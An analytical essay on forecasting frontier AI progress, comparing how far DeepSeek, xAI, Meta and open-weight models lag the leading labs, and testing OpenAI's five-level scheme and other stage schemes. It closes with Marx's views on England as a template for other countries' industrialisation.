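The second equation is the same for every family, but each family has its own θ and ν, which measure how efficiently its recipe turns compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to weaker models, then used it to predict GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks. This is good evidence that the relation between skills holds across developers. The relation between compute and skill generalises only in form, because θ and ν have to be estimated for each family.

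*Sloth* (Maia Polo et al., 2024) reduces the amount of data needed from each model family. It assumes that a few hidden skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, depend on model size and training data in a way that families largely share, apart from differences in efficiency. A developer can then take most of the scaling law from other families, but still needs to estimate the rest using a small model of its own. Neither method forecasts when the developer will improve its training recipe.

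Ho and colleagues had to borrow in the other direction, from one developer to the field. To estimate how fast algorithms improve, they needed to know how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays fixed. They had enough data on only three families, all of them Meta's:

| Family | Gain from ten times the compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
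| LLaMA | 0.41 units | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 units | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 units | 20 times (7 to 50) |

If more compute produces a smaller gain, better algorithms must account for more of the frontier's progress. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the field, a sixfold improvement each year, uses the average of the three families. They couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different, and they trusted its result less than the others. If one company's families disagree this much, there's little reason to expect their average to be right for OpenAI or Google.

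### Score profiles and future rates

A model's benchmark scores are easier to predict than its lab's future rate of progress because a few of the scores are enough to estimate the model's overall capability. In Epoch AI's formula, a score depends on C − D, the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Once C is estimated, the remaining error in predicting the other scores comes from the lab's specialities and noise in the tests. Predicting next year's score requires an estimate of next year's C, which depends on budgets, new training methods and decisions that the lab may not have made yet.

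The two kinds of prediction also draw on very different amounts of data. All 34 models in Amin's table help show how coding and science scores go together. But five of the ten labs have only one model there, so the table gives only five rates, one for each remaining lab, and xAI's comes from two models. Dividing the period into shorter stretches gives more rates, but each is noisier, and they aren't independent because a shared change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, affects several labs at once.

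To test rates of progress properly, a researcher would pick a past date, hide one lab's later results and forecast them in three ways: from the lab's own record, from the other labs' average rate, and from the leader's level a few months earlier. The researcher would repeat this for every lab and many dates, using only benchmark scores available by each date. Labs that released few models or fell far behind would have to stay in the sample, because leaving them out would make every method look more accurate than it is.

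## Developers that started later: DeepSeek, xAI and Meta

Forecasting a company's level from the leader's earlier level works only if the lag between them stays steady. DeepSeek, xAI and Meta are a good test of this because all three trailed OpenAI but had very different resources. DeepSeek was short of chips, xAI built some of the world's largest clusters, and Meta had plenty of money but went a year between flagship models.

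Epoch AI's capability scores up to the middle of August 2026 put all three on one scale. In this table, a model's lag is the time since any developer first released a model that scored at least as high:

| Company | Model | Released | ECI | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 |
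| DeepSeek | R1 (new version) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (new version) | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6.2 |
| xAI | Grok 2 (new version) | December 2024 | 130.8 | 3.0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 3.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 2.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 3.0 |
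| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 6.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 122.6 | 13.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 4.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 5.9 |

The lags are only rough estimates, although they are given with decimals. DeepSeek's August model would be about five months behind at one end of its 90% interval and about eight at the other. In November 2026, Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index, so newer scores may differ a little. The lags are measured between release dates, and a lab can have a model working well before it releases it. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it.

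By August 2026, DeepSeek, xAI and Meta were within one point of each other and about six months behind, but they had reached that position in very different ways.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese trading fund, High-Flyer. Lynskey says in *LLM History Series* that the fund had reportedly gathered tens of thousands of Nvidia chips before American export controls took effect. That is a lot for a start-up but not for a company competing with OpenAI, and much of DeepSeek's research was about using each chip more efficiently.

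DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters work on any given token: 37 billion out of 671 billion. It also compresses the record of earlier text that a model has to keep in memory while it writes. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek developed a method called GRPO, which does without the second model that usually estimates how good an answer ought to be. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's reward r becomes

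A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely.

The well-known $5.6 million cost of V3 comes from DeepSeek's own technical report. It covers 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure is believable for what it covers. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. To do that in the reported hours, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its rated speed.

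But $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, not the earlier experiments and failed attempts, the staff, or the later training that turned V3 into R1. These can easily cost more than the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, and calls many claims about R1's cheapness overstated.

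R1 was still very efficient. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch's guess for OpenAI's o1, though that guess assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. DeepSeek then kept improving its models with little extra training compute. V3.2 came eleven months after V3 and scored 13 points higher, but Epoch AI estimates that it took only 27% more compute, or 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That rate of improvement is close to the frontier's, and most of the gain must have come from better methods and data.

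DeepSeek's lag was one month with R1, but has been between five and nine months since May 2025. R1 could get so close because OpenAI had only just introduced reasoning models, and the early gains from the technique were large and cheap for a company that copied it quickly. Extrapolating from V2, V3 and R1 would have led a forecaster to expect DeepSeek to take the lead in 2025.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company tried to catch up by building bigger clusters than anyone else. It opened the first, Colossus, in Memphis in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Colossus 2 is now the world's largest AI data centre.

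xAI got less capability from its compute than it should have. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which it labels speculative, are 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored three points higher with about an eighth of the compute. That December, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of its compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, which seems hard to dispute.

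For fourteen months, xAI's lag was nearly constant, with every major Grok model three or four months behind the frontier. Grok 4.5 then scored less than two points higher than Grok 4.20, released almost five months earlier. The frontier rose by more than six points in that time, and xAI's lag more than doubled. Grok 4.6 added another two points five weeks later, so Grok 4.5 may have been one weak release. Either way, xAI did not follow OpenAI's path with a delay, because it used far more compute to reach similar scores and did not take the lead after building the largest data centre.

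### Meta

Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models in 2023, at first only to researchers, and continued to release weights openly through Llama 4. In July 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward".

Llama 3.1-405B shows how much a lag depends on the way it is measured. It was the first Meta model to score higher than GPT-4, and it came out sixteen months after GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a separate benchmark called WeirdML, also finds that open models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level. But the frontier had moved so little in the meantime that the first model to reach Llama 3.1-405B's score had come out only a month before it. Both lags are correct because they measure different things. scaling01 warns in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US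 Frontier?* that forward-looking and backward-looking gaps are not the same.

Llama 4 was a disappointment. Maverick, the stronger of the two models released in April 2025, scored no higher than DeepSeek-V3 had in December 2024, and well below DeepSeek's R1. Meta also damaged trust in its results by entering an unreleased version, tuned for conversation, in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta discussed abandoning the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in favour of a closed one.

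Meta then hired heavily from other labs and released nothing comparable until Muse Spark in April 2026. It offered Muse Spark as a service and kept the weights private, although it said it would eventually publish open versions. The release cut the lag between Meta's best public model and the frontier from nineteen months to under five. The new lag depends on when the index was calculated. Epoch AI's scores from late May 2026 put Muse Spark at 155.1, which would have made it only two months behind.

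Neither a constant lag nor a shrinking one fits the record of these later developers. Meta paused, rebuilt its team and returned with a different kind of product.

### How far behind are open models?

Most published estimates of the lag between models compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Since Meta turned away from open weights, these comparisons have mostly been between Chinese and American developers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

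Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best model in the world by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. To measure the lag on each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of comparisons on resampled benchmark scores.

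That rule is generous. A stricter one, which requires the open model's central score to be higher, puts the lag for 2026 at six months. The gap in points supports the longer figure, since it averaged eight points and the frontier takes almost seven months to gain that many. The lag is shorter for one newer model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which scored 157.3 in July 2026 and was 4.4 months behind under the stricter rule.

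The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, each attempted five times. The other, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

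Comparisons of this kind for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, show how much the estimated lag depends on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) bases its estimate on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, while the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own tests.

| Measure | Closed model with similar results | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
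|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| ECI, central scores | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

The lags for the same model differ by a factor of two. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the big jumps of April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. The newest figures, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are at the longer end, with a lag of six to seven months on cyber for GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly in September.

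### Do equal scores mean equal models?

The main objection to all these lag estimates is that followers may tune their models to public tests, a concern Epoch AI raises about its own index.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best-documented case. CAISI (2026) calculated that the model was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but about eight months behind on the tests CAISI had chosen in advance, level with GPT-5. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's six tests in mathematics, science and fixing software bugs, and was within five points on the other two. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the remaining three tests: a non-public set of abstract puzzles, a non-public programming test, and a cyber test that CAISI had put together.

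Some of that pattern arises because both models scored over 90% on all the mathematics tests, which left no room for a large gap. But a model tuned to public benchmarks should do worse on the puzzles and the programming test. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested whether Kimi K3 could turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. It scored 32%, up from GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never ran its own code on the target, which the best closed models did in 20 of 41 cases on average. On the simulated network it reached step 17, against 28.5 for the leaders. A model can therefore have a respectable average score and still lack a particular ability, which may be the one people most want to forecast.

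Outside tests can also underrate Chinese models. Testers often run them through third-party hosts, which may serve them poorly. AISI says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. The ECI is built mainly on public tests but does not overrate V4 Pro, which it puts 8.5 months behind, in line with CAISI's estimate.

The practical gap may have been widest for R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that generated Anthropic's revenue. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but R1 wasn't a substitute for o1 in paid work, even though it lagged by only a month on benchmarks.

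If public tests always understate the lag by the same factor, a forecaster can correct for it. But a company that starts tuning to the tests between two measurements will appear to be catching up, even if it isn't.

### Why following is cheaper

A developer that starts later already knows that a result is achievable. After Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rough equivalent within seven months from a high-level description. Epoch AI estimates that the team's model used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. It scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Alexander Gerschenkron made a similar argument about countries that industrialised late.

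Published methods, staff who change jobs and falling chip prices also help developers that started later. Open release may help too. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that wide use of Chinese models leads to further improvements, and counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. But leaders can read the same papers and download the same weights. A developer that knows a method may also take months to release a model that uses it. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, yet Anthropic didn't release one for five months.

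Training on a stronger model's answers is the shortcut that helps later developers most. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, about four billion tokens, to train smaller Qwen models. Narrow skills were much easier to copy than broad ones. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on GPQA's science questions, against 71.5%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

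Epoch AI guesses that copying other models' answers cuts the compute needed for broad ability severalfold, but probably less than tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. The sixfold saving in training tokens for the model Olmo 3 is an upper bound on the effect of copying, because its developers changed other things too. Leaders can also limit copying by keeping their best models private, and followers still have to do their own reinforcement learning.

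A rough sum turns these savings into months. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, s the factor the follower saves by copying, b the capability gained from ten times the compute, and g the frontier's yearly gain. Then

lag in years = b × log<sub>10</sub>(R/s) / g

In Ho and colleagues' figures, b averages 0.38 across Meta's three model families and g is 0.55. At these values, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about eight months behind, or four to five months if copying cut the compute it needs to a third. The shorter lag is about what people have measured for Chinese developers, but the match could be luck because b varies so much between the families.

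The formula implies that a lag stays constant only while the compute ratio does. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the ratio between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much so far. It expects the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, and the gap could easily widen. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Under the formula, another tenfold increase in the ratio would add eight months to the lag. The formula fails for xAI, which had more compute than its rivals but was not ahead of them.

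### Using the leader's rate for a follower

A small hindcast compares two ways of forecasting these companies' scores. Both start from the score of each company's most recent main model in July 2025 and extend it to August 2026. One uses the company's own recent rate of improvement, and the other uses the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. Forecasters could already have estimated the frontier's rate in July 2025, because scores had risen at 14.6 points a year from o1-mini to o3-pro.

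| Company | Starting model | Forecast from own rate | Forecast from frontier's rate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 (May 2025) | 167.5 | 158.9 | 155.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 177.7 | 162.2 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 140.7 | 151.7 | 155.2 |

(The own rates run from V3, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1-405B.)

The average error is 16 points using the companies' own rates and 4.4 points using the frontier's rate. If the frontier rises in a straight line, using its rate is the same as assuming that each company's lag stays constant. None of the three companies kept a constant lag, but assuming one produced much smaller errors than extrapolating from each company's own recent record. Those records were short, and DeepSeek's and xAI's included the one-off jump to reasoning.

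DeepSeek's progress since May 2025 is best described by a constant lag of roughly five to nine months. A constant lag also described xAI's progress until February 2026, but it is too early to say whether its new lag of six months will hold or grow. Meta needs a separate account, because its progress depended on a change of team and strategy that could not have been predicted from earlier scores. All three also had the money or talent to keep competing. Mistral gained only half as much as the frontier in the year to April 2026, and would have scored about six points below the same kind of forecast.

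## OpenAI's five levels and the order in which other labs moved

Developers that progress at different speeds could still pass through the same stages, or levels, in the same order. A stage scheme lists those stages.

The best-known scheme in AI comes from OpenAI, whose leaders showed it to employees in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording:

| Level | Name | Description |
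|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* describes a Reasoner as a system that solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools, and an Agent as one that can spend several days taking actions for a user. It also reports that OpenAI's executives put the company on level 1, close to level 2. The list was still a work in progress, and later that month OpenAI posted that it was developing levels to "categorize and track AI progress", as Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) records.

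None of OpenAI's five levels is labelled AGI. Goldman (2024) asked in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* whether AGI meant level 4, level 5 or something beyond. OpenAI had a financial interest in the answer, because Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI.

### How OpenAI's leaders dated the levels

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, two months after the staff meeting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that moving from level 1 to level 2 had taken a while but that level 3 would follow quickly, as McKay reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*. In January 2025, he suggested that 2025 would be the year of agents. By June, OpenAI had released three agents: Operator, Deep Research and Codex, according to *Sam Altman thinks AI will have novel insights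 next year* (2025).

These forecasts came true, but they were partly announcements of OpenAI's own plans. At the July 2024 meeting, OpenAI's leaders had also demonstrated a research project that they thought showed human-like reasoning. OpenAI released Operator in the same month as Altman's remark about agents. A company that lists its next steps and then builds them will tend to confirm its own order, which is little evidence of what another company will build.

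Altman's next forecast, in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), was that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 may bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called this bold, depending on the "may" and on what the terms meant. In August 2026, roughly on schedule, Altman said he expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model to invent new things in a meaningful way, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). But by September 2026 OpenAI was also dating milestones that aren't among its five levels. These included robots and the "automated research intern" it announced that month, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

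### Three readings of a stage scheme

People can mean quite different things when they say that AI development has stages:

| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Each system belongs on one level, and informed people agree which | Many systems that fit two levels or none, or that informed people place differently |
| Usual order | Most developers reach the levels in this order | About as many developers reversing the order as following it |
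| Necessary sequence | No developer can reach a level without the abilities of the levels below it | One system that reaches a level without those abilities |

Forecasters can't predict what a company will do from a classification alone. If companies usually reach the levels in the same order, forecasters can estimate what is likely to come next, and if that order were necessary, they could also rule out some events, such as a company without a Reasoner launching an Agent this year.

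OpenAI's post about categorising progress is consistent with reading the levels as a classification. Altman went further in autumn 2024, when, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself*, he said that reasoning models would make agents possible, which would in turn lead to systems that innovate. But he also said that month-to-month progress was probably best seen as a smooth exponential, and in 2025 he wrote of "one smooth curve". The Decoder reports that OpenAI also came to see AGI as a continuous process. If progress is smooth, somebody has to choose where each level begins, and that choice affects the date at which a company reaches it.

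The list is hard to apply even as a classification. Altman said in October 2024 that o1 had clearly reached level 2, but the video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* points out that o1-preview scored only 7.7% on SciCode, a test built from scientific research problems. The video also puts the average score of PhD-level scholars on GPQA, a set of science questions, at about 60%, whereas Aschenbrenner gave about 80% for experts. The two figures may refer to different versions of the test. By the lower figure, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had arguably reached level 2 before OpenAI announced its levels.

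The upper levels overlap. Infobae reports that in a demonstration of Astra, 16 agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, solved the parts and put together a possible proof. The system took actions (level 3), helped with an invention (level 4) and worked somewhat like an organisation (level 5), so a judge could argue for any of the three.

*Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a LessWrong essay, objects that the scheme's upper levels describe superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a human-like but faster mind as a form of superintelligence, so even a level 2 system might qualify if it ran quickly enough. OpenAI's descriptions omit speed and cost, although both affect what people can do with a system.

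### What five labs released first

The next table lists the first public system of each kind from each of five developers. An agent here is a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as operating a computer or researching a question online.

| Developer | Chatbot | Reasoning model | Agent | Which came first, reasoning or agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | Operator, January 2025 | Reasoning, by four months |
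| Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Computer use, October 2024 | Agent, by four months |
| Google | Bard, March 2023 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 | Deep Research, December 2024 | Agent, by eight days |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM Chat, November 2023 | R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 | V3.1, August 2025 | Reasoning, by nine months |
| xAI | Grok, November 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | DeepSearch, February 2025 | Same day |

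(DeepSeek's agent date is the least certain, because V3.1 was a model promoted for agent tasks and not a finished agent.)

All five developers started with a chatbot. Two of them, including OpenAI, then released a reasoning model before an agent, two released an agent first, and one released both together. Google's agent came only eight days before its reasoning model, which is weak evidence of a different order because both systems must have been in development for months. Anthropic's four-month gap is a better counterexample. Its computer-use feature let Claude look at a screen, move the cursor and type, and the model behind it was not a reasoning model in the sense that o1 was.

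This is poor evidence for a usual order, though five developers could never have given strong evidence. If each of the four without a tie had been equally likely to go either way, all four would have followed OpenAI's order one time in sixteen by chance. They also watched and copied one another, so they don't count as four separate tests. (Scale analysis, which researchers have used on past societies, is a more thorough way to check such an order.)

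The result also depends on how much an agent must be able to do. In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT order groceries and search for flights. If those count as "systems that can take actions", OpenAI reached level 3 a year and a half before level 2, contrary to the order in its own list. But if an agent must be able to work for several days, as in Bloomberg's account, none of the agents in the table would count. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week suggests that level 3 in this stricter sense arrived only after all five developers had reasoning models, although the time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs.

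OpenAI's order holds only under the strict definition of agents, but Altman's forecast then fails, because 2025 was the year of agents only under the loose one. A forecaster has to use the same definition for both the order and the date.

### Levels that name products

Some of the levels describe a kind of product more than a capability. GPT-3 could already write fluent English in 2020, and OpenAI turned a later version into a chatbot by training it to converse and giving it a simple website. Anthropic likewise launched computer use as a feature of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, months after customers began using the first version. A model can therefore change level when its developer gives it a new interface or new tools.

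OpenAI's fifth level, "Organizations", may not describe a separate ability. If level 3 agents became cheap and reliable enough, many copies of the same agent might be able to do the work of an organisation. The obstacles would then be coordination and cost, and a rival with equally good models but fewer chips could remain a level behind.

Dates for product categories also depend on when companies choose to launch. If the rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within weeks of o1 is right, Anthropic could build them before or around the time it released computer use. The public order would then reflect a decision about what to sell first. That order would still be an exception for anyone forecasting products, but it would no longer show that a lab can build an agent without first knowing how to build a reasoning model.

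### Discoveries outside the sequence

Google DeepMind's work in mathematics is a more serious challenge to the view that the levels must be reached in order. In October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, it published AlphaTensor, which treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game. Each move stood for one multiplication of numbers, and the goal was to finish in as few moves as possible. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications. The best previous method, known since 1969, needed 49.

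FunSearch followed in December 2023, nine months before o1. A language model wrote variations on a short program, a second program ran and scored them, and the best ones went back to the language model as examples. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

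AlphaTensor and FunSearch both "aid in invention", though AlphaTensor couldn't hold a conversation and FunSearch didn't need a reasoning model. OpenAI's own history has similar cases at a lower level. Altman mentioned two of them at the October 2024 conference, a robotic hand and a program that played the video game Dota. Both took actions in pursuit of a goal years before ChatGPT.

The natural defence is that the levels concern general systems. Bloomberg describes them as tiers on the way to AGI, and Altman brought up the hand and the Dota program as examples of things that obviously weren't AGI. AlphaTensor could do only one kind of mathematics. FunSearch contained a fairly general language model, but people had to choose each problem and write a program to score the answers. On this reading, neither was general enough to be an Innovator.

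That seems fair to me as a reading of what OpenAI meant, but it can make the scheme impossible to refute.

If every early discovery counts as narrow because it came early, no discovery can count as out of order. A proper test needs a standard of breadth, such as new results in at least five unrelated fields, that is set in advance and applied equally to OpenAI's systems and those of other labs.

The other half of the defence is that later levels need the abilities of earlier ones. Anthropic's launch of computer use gives this some support. Anthropic reported that Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, while people usually manage over 70%. An agent could be built without a reasoning model, but it wasn't very good. A general model that worked reliably for days without reasoning training would refute the claim. No such model has appeared, but this is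 only weak evidence that one can't exist, because leading developers had little reason to try once reasoning training worked.

### Grading performance and generality separately

Google DeepMind researchers had already proposed a scheme that deals with narrow systems better. In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Morris and colleagues grade performance, or how a system compares with people at a task, separately from generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary (*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025), a Competent system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system beats everyone. Below these is Emerging, the only level that general systems had reached by about 2024. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level.

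AlphaTensor doesn't contradict DeepMind's levels, because a high grade for a narrow system implies nothing about general ones. OpenAI's order is an empirical claim that could be wrong, but the order of DeepMind's performance grades is true by definition, since any system that reaches the 90th percentile has passed the 50th. Forecasters therefore can't use DeepMind's order to predict which abilities a lab will develop next.

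Two axes also allow developers to advance by different routes. A developer that starts with a narrow Emerging system and moves one step at a time has five possible routes to a general Superhuman one, depending on when its system becomes general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to Morris and colleagues treating generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality, which would make a five-by-five grid with 70 routes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could reach the same point on it by very different routes.

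The general grades require a given performance on "most" tasks, so a system's grade can depend on how "most" is read. A system at the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten and the 40th on the rest is an Expert if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging, two grades lower, if it means eight out of ten. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that the percentiles need further specification and that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the benchmarks. It credits the scheme with grading autonomy as a third dimension, whereas OpenAI folds autonomy into level 3.

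*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the 2023 levels as a first step and proposes a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. A profile comparing a system with people on each ability could show two labs developing in different directions, which a single level would hide.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes back to a single scale, from AAI-0 to AAI-4, but adds numerical conditions. To reach AAI-2, "Self-Improving AI", a system must keep improving in at least one domain for seven days in a row and make changes to itself that people can audit. AAI-3, "Baby AGI", requires improvement above a set rate in several domains. These conditions are much easier to check than "human-level problem-solving". They also impose a debatable order, because a model that never changes after release can't get past AAI-1, however many jobs it can do.

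OpenAI's latest proposal drops named stages. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared capability thresholds and for labs to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they suggest measuring capability by perplexity but don't say where the first limit should be. Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, where L is the loss in the scaling laws. At a loss of 2, perplexity is about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely ones.

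If the levels are thresholds on a model's loss in predicting text, every lab whose loss falls will pass them in the same order, provided the labs use the same text and adjust for differences in how they split it into tokens. But this measure could miss the kind of step that OpenAI's first list identified. OpenAI's published scores come from before reasoning training, so if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI assumes, the move from level 1 to level 2 would not have changed the loss.

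## Economic stages drawn from England's history

England industrialised before any other country, and for more than 150 years scholars have disagreed about how much its history reveals about other countries. If all countries pass through the same economic stages, Germans, Russians and Argentines can learn about their countries' futures from England's past. Most people who made this argument eventually had to add conditions.

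### Marx restricts his forecast

Karl Marx, in the *Preface to the First German Edition* of *Capital* (1867), warned German readers that a more industrially developed country shows a less developed one "the image of its own future". He relied on England because he considered it the "classic ground" of capitalism, and he compared this to how a physicist studies a process where it is most typical and least disturbed.

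Studying a pure case is a sensible way to look for general laws, but it can be a bad guide to countries where conditions are more mixed. Marx saw some of this in Germany. Factory conditions there were worse than in England because Germany lacked England's Factory Acts, which regulated hours and conditions, and older ways of producing survived alongside the new ones. He still thought no society could skip phases of its development, though it could "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

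Marx soon narrowed the claim. In the French edition of *Capital*, published in the 1870s, he treated England as a picture of the future only for countries "that follow it up the industrial ladder" (Musto, 2022, *When Marx Translated Capital*).

This restriction mattered in Russia, where many peasants held their land in common through village communes, which periodically redistributed the fields among households. Russian socialists disagreed about whether capitalism had to destroy the communes before socialism was possible, and both sides cited *Capital*. After the writer Nikolai Mikhailovsky published an article attributing to Marx a theory of the path every nation must follow, Marx drafted a reply to the journal. He never sent it, and Engels found it among his papers after his death, according to the introduction to Marx's *Letter to Otechestvenniye Zapiski*.

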